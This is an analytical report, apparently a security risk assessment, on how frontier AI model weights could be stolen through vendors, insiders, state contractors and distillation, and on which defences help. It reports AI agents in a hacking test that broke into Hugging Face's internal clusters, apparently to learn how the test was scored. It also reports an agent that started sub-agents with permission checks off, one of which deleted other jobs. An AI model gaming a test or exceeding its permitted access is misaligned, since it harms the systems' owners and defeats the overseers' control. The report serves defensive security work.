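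APT10 and Silk Typhoon both chose suppliers with administrative access to many customers. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are the firms that manage its logins, computers and cloud storage, and the hosts that run its models. A call centre is much less useful for gaining this kind of access. Many of the vendors in recorded breaches by criminals are call centres, so relying on those records may draw attention to the wrong vendors.

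That difference is shrinking, because criminals now attack the better-connected suppliers too. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, hackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic thinks AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individual hackers, and that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Anthropic drew this evidence from cases it noticed and considered notable, so we can't use it to estimate how common such attacks are.

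### Hackers who sell to the state

Some hackers work both for a government and for themselves. In March 2025, US prosecutors unsealed charges against two police officers and eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese technology company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, i-Soon had more than 100 employees at times and worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. It charged the ministries about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more to analyse the contents.

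i-Soon did some of its hacking to order, but in other cases it broke in on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had found to one bureau or another. After it got into the email server of a large American religious organisation, people in the scheme offered the two ministries access to the inboxes. At least one government customer became interested and gave them further directions.

i-Soon had government customers but was not especially skilled. It sent phishing emails to more than a hundred accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and failed to get in. A former employee's attack on the Commerce Department also failed, partly because one of the department's agencies required two-factor authentication. A contractor like this may be closer in ability to a crime syndicate than to a state's best operators.

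The indictment also gives some idea of what a state might pay for weights. The seller of Mistral's code wanted $25,000, which is within i-Soon's price range for a single inbox. The $50 million state payment imagined earlier would be two-thirds of the $75 million in annual revenue that i-Soon's executives expected by 2025. A local bureau would be very unlikely to pay that much, though a national programme might.

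The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) describes two freelancers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, who allegedly sold stolen US information to the Chinese government. In 2013, Yin told an associate that he wanted to break into a big target and hoped to earn enough from the data to buy a car. The FBI says security companies track the pair's activities under several names, including Silk Typhoon.

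Microsoft calls Silk Typhoon a state actor. But the FBI alleges in *Yin Kecheng*, a wanted notice, that the two men supplied stolen data to various customers, only some of whom had connections to the Chinese government and military. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a name like Silk Typhoon covers a set of methods and machines that several people with different employers may share. A forecaster who sorts breaches into "criminal" and "state" would have to put some of this group's work under both.

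The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* describes a similar, earlier American case, in which two men allegedly stole business secrets and COVID-19 research while also attacking victims for personal profit. The FBI says that using freelancers and private companies gives the Chinese government plausible deniability, so it has a reason to keep the distinction between state hacking and hacking for profit unclear.

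### North Korea's thefts for money

North Korea has the resources of a state but, like a criminal, often wants money. In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reported that US agencies held a North Korean group responsible. Binance first traced the theft to an engineer's laptop and later found other points of breach.

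A researcher who follows the group told Greig that it quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and they then carry the risk of losing the money. The Coinbase criminals reportedly divided their work similarly.

The attackers at Binance were financially motivated, but few crime syndicates could have done what they did. Placing people who steal for money at OC3 or below is usually reasonable, with North Korea as the main exception. If North Korea tried to steal a developer's weights for profit, the developer would still face state hackers.

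North Korea probably has little reason to steal weights for resale. According to figures Greig cites from the analysis firm Chainalysis, it is responsible for almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026, with an average reported loss of $185 million per attack. That is more than nine times the ransom criminals demanded from Coinbase, and stolen cryptocurrency is much easier to turn into cash than a stolen model.

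North Korea also earns money by getting its citizens hired for remote programming jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen names. Local helpers often receive the company's laptop and keep it running so that the worker seems to be in the right country. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that had placed such workers at more than 300 American companies. Most of these workers want wages, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' source code and demanded a ransom for it.

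Getting someone hired under a false name could work well at vendors, many of which hire large numbers of people remotely. That person would have the same access as any other employee, so a state service wouldn't need to bribe anyone. At a data-labelling firm, they would have access to training material and perhaps to a model's interface. A programmer at an inference host might get close to weights. Copying a terabyte through a remotely controlled laptop would be slow and conspicuous, so the worker would more likely help others break in by passing on passwords and descriptions of the host's systems.

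### How a criminal's foothold could reach a state

A criminal who breaches a vendor but can't reach the weights may be able to sell that access to someone who can. The US Treasury says Zhou has sold access to compromised networks, as well as stolen data, since at least 2018, according to The Record. Access is easier to sell than weights, and the seller doesn't need to know what it leads to.

Suppose a group breaks into an inference host to steal keys for LLMjacking, as the group at Fireworks apparently did. It also finds an administrator's login for the machines that store customers' models. It has no use for the login and offers it to a broker, who sells it to a contractor like i-Soon. The contractor offers it to several government bureaus until one buys it and has its own specialists use it. Nobody has publicly described such a sale involving an AI developer's vendor, but brokers do sell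 access, and i-Soon did offer bureaus things they hadn't asked for.

Even rare sales of this kind could add a lot to the risk. In the first invented example of a vendor breach, criminals had a 45% chance of gaining a foothold at a developer in a given year and a 0.18% chance of stealing its weights. Suppose one foothold in twenty ends up with a state service, which then has a 20% chance of reaching the weights and, if it reaches them, a 50% chance of copying them out. The yearly chance of theft by the state would be 0.45 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.23%. Adding the risk from the criminals themselves would bring the total to about 0.4%, more than twice the original figure. Criminal break-ins would then contribute to the theft of weights even if the criminals had no interest in weights.

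The state would have to act before the victim noticed the break-in and cancelled the stolen passwords, or create another way in. Microsoft saw Silk Typhoon add user accounts and clear the logs of its actions, which would help it keep its access after the original login stopped working.

Stolen access to AI models already reaches buyers this way. Anthropic says Chinese AI companies get around its ban on use from China through resellers known as "transfer stations". It says these resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and often use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. A key that a criminal steals from a vendor could therefore help a Chinese developer train a model.

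### Copying a model's abilities without its weights

These companies use the access for distillation. If a state mainly wants its companies to catch up, distillation may make stealing weights unnecessary.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The operations then grew, and Anthropic's September report attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot AI.

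Accusations about Kimi K3 were harder to assess at first. In July, the White House science official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier*, 2026). Researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claim, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot AI had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

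The same month, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of the companies' AI development. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but that is very different from ordering them, and the companies had obvious commercial reasons of their own.

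Part of the agencies' account can't be right as written. It says that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, so those two models could have helped only with later versions of V3. Anthropic's claims about its own service are more reliable because it could see the accounts and requests, although it competes with the companies it accuses.

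The companies said little, and the Chinese government replied in their place. None of the three had responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed reported on them, and Moonshot AI did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that in September the ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

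The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic agrees, but this doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts and stolen keys.

A state deciding whether to steal weights may not care much who is right, because good models are already available. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put China's lag behind the United States in July at a few months, and K3's weights were free to download before the end of that month. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, a state that steals a new model gets it about six months before it could download something similar for free. That might not justify a year's work and $10 million, unless the state had an urgent use for the model or could keep stealing its successors.

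Dangerous abilities may not stay exclusive for long, even when developers restrict access to them. Ruberry reports that Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. That was less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, so Z.ai seems to have reached this level without copying them directly. It may have benefited from distilling other models. Anthropic's research found that copying a model's general reasoning can improve hacking ability even when few of the copied exchanges concern hacking.

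### What distillation cannot supply

Distillation requires querying the model. An outsider can't distil a model that the developer is still testing or has given only to trusted customers, unless they first get unauthorised access, as the Discord group did with Mythos Preview. A state that wanted such a model before rivals caught up would have to steal its weights or find a way to use it.

Distillation also produces an imitation, which may do well on the tasks in the copied exchanges and worse on others. The distiller still needs a capable model of its own to train. Anthropic says large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so it offers much less to a country without an AI industry. Such a country could run stolen weights on a few dozen chips, though it could also run K3 on that many.

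Distilling a model also reveals information to its developer. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also found that Moonshot AI was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers for training. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had loaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The customer thought they were using a Chinese model, but the material went to an American company. A state with its own copy of the weights could work on secret material without the risk of exposing it to the developer.

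Weights also let their holder study the model. Users normally can't see Claude's full reasoning, so the distillers had to develop tricks to extract it. With the weights, a state could read all of the reasoning and run millions of experiments to find inputs that make the model fail. This would matter most if the state's rivals used the same model for sensitive work, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. The state could learn something about o3 by questioning it through a public service, but OpenAI could see the questions. The state could also study a distilled imitation, but weaknesses found there might not exist in the original. To search thoroughly and in private, the state would need the actual weights, which it would have to get from OpenAI, a host or a customer that has a copy.

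## How have model weights been lost so far, and what can the record show?

The best-known losses of model weights, from the image company NovelAI in 2022, Meta in 2023 and Mistral AI in 2024, became public because someone posted the files publicly online. A state that stole a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Three models that anyone could download

NovelAI launched a service that draws anime-style pictures on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers attacked its server and released the model and its training code. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, note that people could then make the same kind of picture at home for free, while NovelAI charged $10 to $25 a month. Because NovelAI had built the model by training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on anime pictures, the hackers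 gained mainly what NovelAI had added. The same would be true of a thief who stole the fine-tuned models that companies keep at hosts.

The leak had large effects outside NovelAI. Zhang and colleagues studied 197,068 orders on a Chinese platform where customers hire artists. They compared orders for anime characters with orders for wallpaper, which the leaked model was no use for. They report that the average price of anime orders fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because 121% more orders at 64% lower prices would cut revenue by about a fifth. They are consistent as changes in logarithms, which would mean that prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. Artists who had joined the platform before the leak won 97% of the later orders. So the leaked model was worth a lot of money,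 but the hackers had given it away. NovelAI later published the weights of its oldest anime model.

Meta lost control of the weights of its language model LLaMA without any reported break-in. In February 2023 it offered them to researchers and said it would approve access case by case. The next month, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop. Fortune (2023) reported that government organisations also had access, and that Meta said it would continue its open research.

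Sharing weights with many people is risky even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. Suppose a developer approves 300 researchers, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing the files on. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how weights shared with a large group can leak without a skilled attacker.

Mistral had shared its model with far fewer people. In January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. A watermark is a hidden mark that may help a developer find out who leaked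 a file, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

The leaked model was old, but The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests and beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. RAND counted one, or arguably two, leading models that had leaked irreversibly, based on the LLaMA and Mistral leaks.

These files were also much easier to move than a leading model is now. Judging by its name, miqu-1-70b has 70 billion parameters. At 4.5 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's average, the model would take up about 39 gigabytes, a fortieth of K3's size, and copying it at 100 megabits a second would take less than an hour.

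Later losses look more like ordinary crime. Extortionists stole a healthcare company's AI model, and intruders at Fireworks may also have copied incomplete models.

| Loss | How the weights got out | What the person or group did next |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Hackers attacked the developer's server | Published them |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | A leak after Meta shared them with approved researchers | Published them |
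| Mistral, January 2024 | An early-access customer's employee leaked them | Published them |
| Healthcare organisation, reported in 2026 | Attackers stole them along with drug research | Demanded money |
| Fireworks' customers, October 2026 | Intruders reached incomplete models at a host | Not publicly known |

The first three losses happened without anyone bribing a support agent or poisoning a software package. A forecaster in 2021 who had studied only criminal vendor breaches would have expected the wrong methods and the wrong motive. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks support a narrower claim that weights are less safe once outsiders have their own copies. Mistral's customer, though not a vendor, held a working model that the developer couldn't guard, as an inference host does.

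### An employee who took AI secrets but no weights

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said that over the year from May 2022 he copied at least 500 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left. The files described Google's AI chips, the network that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine.

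Limits on outgoing traffic that would slow a theft of weights would hardly affect a theft like this. The evidence in the case covered more than 2,000 pages. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 6 megabytes of plain text, which takes 48 seconds to send at 1 megabit a second. Drawings would add to the total, but it would still be far smaller than a leading model's weights.

Ding had commercial plans. A Chinese technology company, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer while he still worked at Google, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described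 the theft as for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

The judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August but upheld his convictions for stealing trade secrets. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

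On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the US State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions affected five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

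On a list of thefts sorted by motive, Ding would have moved from "state" to "private gain" in August, although what he had copied had not changed. This is a problem for any forecast that relies on such lists, because most motive labels rest on much less evidence than an 11-day trial provides.

The sentence was also far below the ten-year maximum for each trade-secrets count. It might do less to deter someone at a host from stealing weights than the long prison term one would expect. But a court might punish the theft of a complete and dangerous model much more harshly.

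Outsiders also break in through employees. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reports that a hacker infected the computer of an employee at Suno, an AI music company, and got credentials for the company's GitHub and cloud accounts. The hacker reportedly obtained source code and a list of hundreds of thousands of customers' details. Suno confirmed the hack. Cloud credentials can give access to weights if the account can open the storage that holds them, so the hacker may have been closer to the model than any intruder at an analytics firm or call centre.

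### What breaches in other industries can tell an AI developer

The known losses of weights are too few and too different from one another to give a reliable rate, and statistics on breaches in general are an imperfect substitute. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), one of the largest collections, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. Third parties played a part in 48% of them, up from about 30% a year earlier. Verizon links the rise to companies' growing reliance on outside services and software, so the category includes much more than bribed contractors.

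The 48% figure is a share of breaches, so a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a breach is in a given year without also knowing how many companies had no breach. It also doesn't measure the chance that a vendor breach ends with stolen weights.

The motives behind breaches vary a great deal between industries:

| Industry | Confirmed breaches | Financial motive | Espionage | Third party involved |
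|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 98% | 3% | 34% |
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 99% | 2% | 32% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 87% | 15% | 61% |
| Education | 1,252 | 78% | 21% | 40% |

It is hard to say which of these industries an AI developer most resembles. It holds payment details, as a bank does, and valuable designs, as a manufacturer does, and many of its staff do research somewhat like that done at a university. The choice matters because the share of breaches with an espionage motive is seven times as high in education as in finance. Among ten independent breaches, the chance that at least one involved espionage would be about 26% at the finance rate, 80% at the manufacturing rate and 91% at the education rate. A simple average of the three rates, 13%, is more than four times the finance rate and well below the education rate.

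Some of the differences may come from how Verizon gets its data. Verizon warns that industries face different reporting rules and levels of outside scrutiny, and that some samples are larger than others. Hospitals, for example, often have to report lost patient records, while a manufacturer that loses a design may have no duty to tell anyone. AI developers are too new and too few to have their own row in the table.

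Averages are even less useful for sums of money. The median ransom in Verizon's data was $139,875, and 69% of ransomware victims paid nothing. The Coinbase criminals asked for about 143 times the median because their victim was unusually rich, and a leading AI developer would be an unusual victim too.

### How much thirty breaches without a theft would prove

A forecaster could instead count only breaches at AI developers' vendors. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 30 and that none led to the theft of a complete set of frontier weights. Thirty breaches are too few to measure the rate of a rare event, so this record would not show that the risk is negligible.

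If each breach has the same chance p of ending in theft, and the breaches are independent, the chance of seeing no thefts in 30 breaches is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The rule of three, a common statistical shortcut, divides 3 by the number of trials. For 30 breaches without a theft of weights, it gives an upper bound of 10% on the chance of theft per breach. If the true chance were higher, a run of 30 breaches without a theft would be quite surprising. At 10% per breach, a developer whose vendors suffered ten breaches in a year would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of losing its weights at least once that year.

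The 65% is an upper bound, and the true figure could be far lower. In the earlier invented example of an ordinary vendor, a foothold led to theft 0.4% of the time (0.02 × 0.2), so ten footholds would give a 4% chance of theft. Thirty breaches without a theft are consistent with both 65% and 4%. It would take about 750 such breaches to lower the upper bound for a single foothold to 0.4%.

A best guess at the theft rate requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the count began. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. His rule gives a 1/32 (about 3%) chance that the next breach will end in theft, and a 10/41 (24%) chance that at least one of the next ten will. His assumption is much too pessimistic for a call centre, which has no weights, but it might be less unreasonable for a badly defended host.

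| Assumption | Chance of theft per breach | Chance of at least one theft in ten breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vendor in the earlier invented example | 0.4% | 4% |
| Laplace's rule after 30 breaches without a theft | 3% | 24% |
| 95% upper bound, if someone detects every theft | 10% | 65% |
| 95% upper bound, if someone detects half of all thefts | 20% | 89% |

The weakest assumption is that every breach has the same chance of ending in theft. Suppose 27 of the 30 breaches were at call centres, labelling firms and similar vendors, and only three were at hosts with weights on their machines. The 27 are almost no evidence about hosts, so the upper bound for hosts has to come from the other three. It is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. More call-centre breaches without theft would lower the combined bound without making the weights any safer.

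The result also depends on what counts as a theft. The incomplete models at Fireworks don't count as complete frontier weights. If the forecaster decided that one of the 30 breaches should count, the upper bound would rise from about 10% to about 15%. Thirty is also a generous number. Using only the four incidents at Mixpanel, Mercor, Anthropic's vendor and Fireworks would give an upper bound of 53%, and those four are not a random sample, because companies or reporters made them public.

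### Thefts that nobody notices

A developer whose weights are copied still has the original, so nothing is visibly missing. It might find out from its traffic logs, from a ransom demand or because the files appear online. The losses at NovelAI, Meta and Mistral became public because the files appeared online. If someone had copied LLaMA and run it privately, Meta might never have known. It is therefore unsurprising that the known early losses were all giveaways, and this doesn't prove that most people who take weights want to give them away.

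If half of all thefts go unnoticed, the chance that a breach leads to a detected theft is p/2, so the calculation uses p/2 in place of p. The upper bound doubles to 19%, or about 20% by the rule of three. This assumes that every theft is equally likely to be detected and that nobody reports a theft that never happened.

But detection depends on who the thief is. An extortionist or a leaker who posts a link on 4chan is certain to be noticed, while a state service tries hard not to be. If developers noticed only one state theft in ten, the upper bound on such thefts after 30 breaches would be 95%, so the forecaster could learn almost nothing about states from those breaches.

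To choose its attack methods, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials who specialised in information security, and looked for a real case of each method. For a small number of advanced methods that some states use, it accepted the word of several experts that real cases existed, although the evidence was not public. A forecast built only on published breaches would miss those cases, so the detected operations of groups like APT10 probably understate what states do.

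The same problem affects RAND's feasibility ratings. They are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Anyone can check a rating for a crime syndicate against thousands of recorded crimes, but outsiders have much less evidence for checking a rating for a top state operation. The state rating should therefore have a wider margin of error, even though both ratings appear as a single number from 1 to 5.

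### Why older breaches may be a poor guide to 2027

Even a complete record of past breaches would become less useful if attackers changed. Verizon (2026) notes that its figures come from 2025, before the latest frontier models, and says AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known software flaw from months to hours. The organisations in its study took a median of 43 days to fully fix critical flaws, and fully fixed only 26% of them. A company that takes 43 days might have been in time when attackers needed months, but will usually be too late if they need only hours.

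In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase since September in attacks that used AI tools, though it thought the attackers had become quicker and more persistent without inventing new methods. Verizon's older data also suggests that new methods were rare, since fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. Past breaches may therefore remain a useful guide to how attackers get in for longer than to how often they succeed.

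An attack in July 2026 raised a different problem, because the attacker was neither a criminal nor a state. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish:

1. The agents submitted a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the way Hugging Face processed data and let them run their own code on one of its machines.
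2. They gained wider control of that machine and collected credentials for the company's cloud systems and computing clusters.
3. Over a weekend, they used those credentials to move into several internal clusters, where they reached a limited set of internal datasets.

The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models on its platform. When it published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the agents.

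The agents were OpenAI's and were being tested on their hacking skills. METR found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test would be scored. They were not after money or working for a government. Hugging Face stores both private and public models, so agents seeking weights might have looked in the same place.

The earlier reasoning about what a criminal could earn from a stolen model doesn't apply to such an attacker. An agent that expected a set of weights to help with its task might copy them regardless of their resale value. Nobody can use breaches from before such agents existed to estimate how often this will happen. The agents at Hugging Face also got from a foothold to several internal clusters in a few days. Most criminals who breach an ordinary vendor would fail at this stage and never reach weights.

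If AI mainly makes it easier to reach the weights after a foothold, breach counts won't reflect the added risk. In the first invented example, if the chance of doing so rose from 2% to 8%, the yearly chance of theft would rise from 0.18% to 0.72%, but the developer would see the same number of break-ins as before.

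## Which defences against vendor breaches also protect model weights?

A defence protects model weights if it lowers at least one of the four probabilities in the chain from attempt to theft. In the first invented example of a vendor breach, halving either the chance of a foothold or the chance of copying the weights out would lower the yearly chance of theft from 0.18% to 0.09%. But better security at a call centre affects only attacks that come through it, while a limit on copying affects every attacker who reaches the weights.

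### Lessons that carry over

Giving a vendor only the access its work requires makes an attacker who compromises that vendor less likely to reach the weights. If Coinbase's support software had opened a customer's record only when that customer had asked for help, a bribed agent would have had far fewer records to sell.

An AI developer's vendors may also have more access to models than they need. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own report, describes how contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April and got an access key that also worked on Mythos Preview, a restricted model. This appears to be the incident with the Discord group, although the press gave a different account of how the group got access. People who write training examples for one model don't need a key that works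 on others. A key limited to that one model would have kept the contractors from using Mythos Preview, though neither key would have given them its weights.

An inference host needs the weights to run, so least access there means keeping copies on fewer machines and letting fewer people log in to them. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

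Narrow, short-lived credentials also make it harder for an attacker with a foothold to reach the weights, because a stolen login works only until it expires and only for what it permits. CyberScoop describes a breach, linked to ShinyHunters, in which AI agents did nearly all the work. In about 34 hours, the attackers collected more than 2,100 access tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud from more than 40 organisations. Anthropic makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, according to its February 2026 risk report. Under that rule, a token stolen at the start of such a campaign would be useless for the last 33 hours. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a stolen token shouldn't work on the attacker's own computer. An attacker who controls an employee's computer might get around both rules by waiting for the employee to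 log in and then working from there.

Cutting off a compromised vendor quickly may protect model weights better than the data companies usually use it to protect, such as customer records, because weights take longer to copy. Anthropic contained the labelling contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then they had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy about 7% of a one-terabyte model in 90 minutes, which would be nearly worthless, but could copy the whole model 15 times in two weeks. The time it takes to notice a breach can therefore matter much more than the time it takes to respond. For customer records, even a 90-minute response is too slow, since a thief could copy their text in seconds.

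Cutting off a vendor is also harder when the vendor hosts the weights. A developer can cut off a labelling firm by cancelling its keys, but cutting off an inference host would interrupt service to paying customers and leave the weights on the host's machines. The developer and the host would need to agree in advance who can order the shutdown and how the host will delete its copies.

Monitoring insiders can lower all four probabilities. Someone who expects to get caught may never try, and an alarm may stop someone who tries. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study of algorithmic secrets rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible for attackers of every grade, from amateurs to the best state services. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists an October 2024 plan to plant fake model weights. Nobody needs to open such a decoy for work, so an alarm on it will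 rarely be false.

Such monitoring can have large gaps. In a case that rud.is takes from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent made a mistake, but it has no record to check. Copying weights wouldn't have deleted anything, so a theft by the same route might have gone unnoticed. A developer can also monitor only its own staff and agents this closely. If another company hosts the weights, the developer has to rely on that company's monitoring.

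### Lessons that carry over in part

Many companies review a vendor's security before giving it work. RAND includes such reviews at SL2, and at SL3 it wants the security of the whole supply chain to match the developer's own. A review could reveal, for example, that too many people at a host can log in to the machines that run the model. But a host that scores well and holds a full copy of the weights may still put them at greater risk than a careless labelling firm that has none, so a useful review has to start with what the vendor can reach.

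A review also covers a vendor's security only as it stands on the day of the review. Mercor's breach began with compromised software that was available for only a few hours, so a review the week before would not have caught it. Scanning every software package as it arrives, which Anthropic's 2024 plans also included, is a better defence against that kind of attack.

A review of vendors also cannot find the developer's own mistakes. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors for eleven months because of a setting in Anthropic's own systems. This affected roughly 50,000 people, whom only the vendors had vetted. According to rud.is, the same setting turned off the log of what the filters would have caught, which helps explain why the gap lasted so long.

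Monitoring needs more adjustment. A company that guards customer data can set an alarm for an agent who opens many more records than colleagues do. This alarm works badly for weights because servers legitimately read the entire model whenever they start up, so a theft could look just like a restart in a count of files opened. It is more useful to know who requested the files, whether anyone approved the request, and how much data then left the network. The developer can collect this information in the same central logs and search it with the same software, but it has to write new alarms.

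### Repairs after the event

Coinbase's repayments and warnings have no equivalent for weights, because a developer can't recall or disable a stolen copy. Insurance could replace some of the developer's lost sales, but the thief would still have a working model. An investigation is still worthwhile, mainly because it may help the developer close the route before someone steals the next model.

An exchange might reasonably accept some risk of a breach and set money aside to repay its customers. A developer whose model could help someone cause mass casualties can't repair that harm with money, so it needs to spend nearly all of its budget for theft on prevention.

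### What RAND adds at each level

RAND's five security levels are cumulative, and the measures for weights become much stricter after SL2.

| Level | Main additions for the weights | What it adds for suppliers | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls, access logs, encryption where practical | Check that software is reputable | Not specified |
| SL2 | Few, central copies on monitored servers; a log of every sensitive interaction | Review vendors' security | Not specified |
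| SL3 | Interfaces that make copying hard; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme | Supply chain as secure as the developer | Two |
| SL4 | Isolated storage; limits on output built into hardware; encryption during use | Strict list of approved software | Four |
| SL5 | Storage cut off from every outside network, except for production use | Software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers | Eight |

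Central storage comes early because other controls depend on it. A developer can't log access to a copy it has forgotten about.

RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The criminals who breached Coinbase got in by bribing insiders. A developer could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still lack an adequate defence against bribed insiders, one of the best-known methods in vendor breaches.

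SL3 addresses bribery by limiting what an authorised person can do. A researcher sends requests to a small, carefully checked program, which can run the model or report a measurement but has no command for copying out the weights file. Criminals who bribe the researcher can therefore use the model for a while, but to get the weights they would also have to break the program or recruit the people who approve exceptions.

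At SL4, RAND no longer trusts ordinary software to enforce the most important rules. An attacker who takes over a server can switch off a limit that the server applies to itself. A separate device on the cable can instead limit data to a fixed amount per second. The server doesn't control this device, so the attacker would have to defeat it as well.

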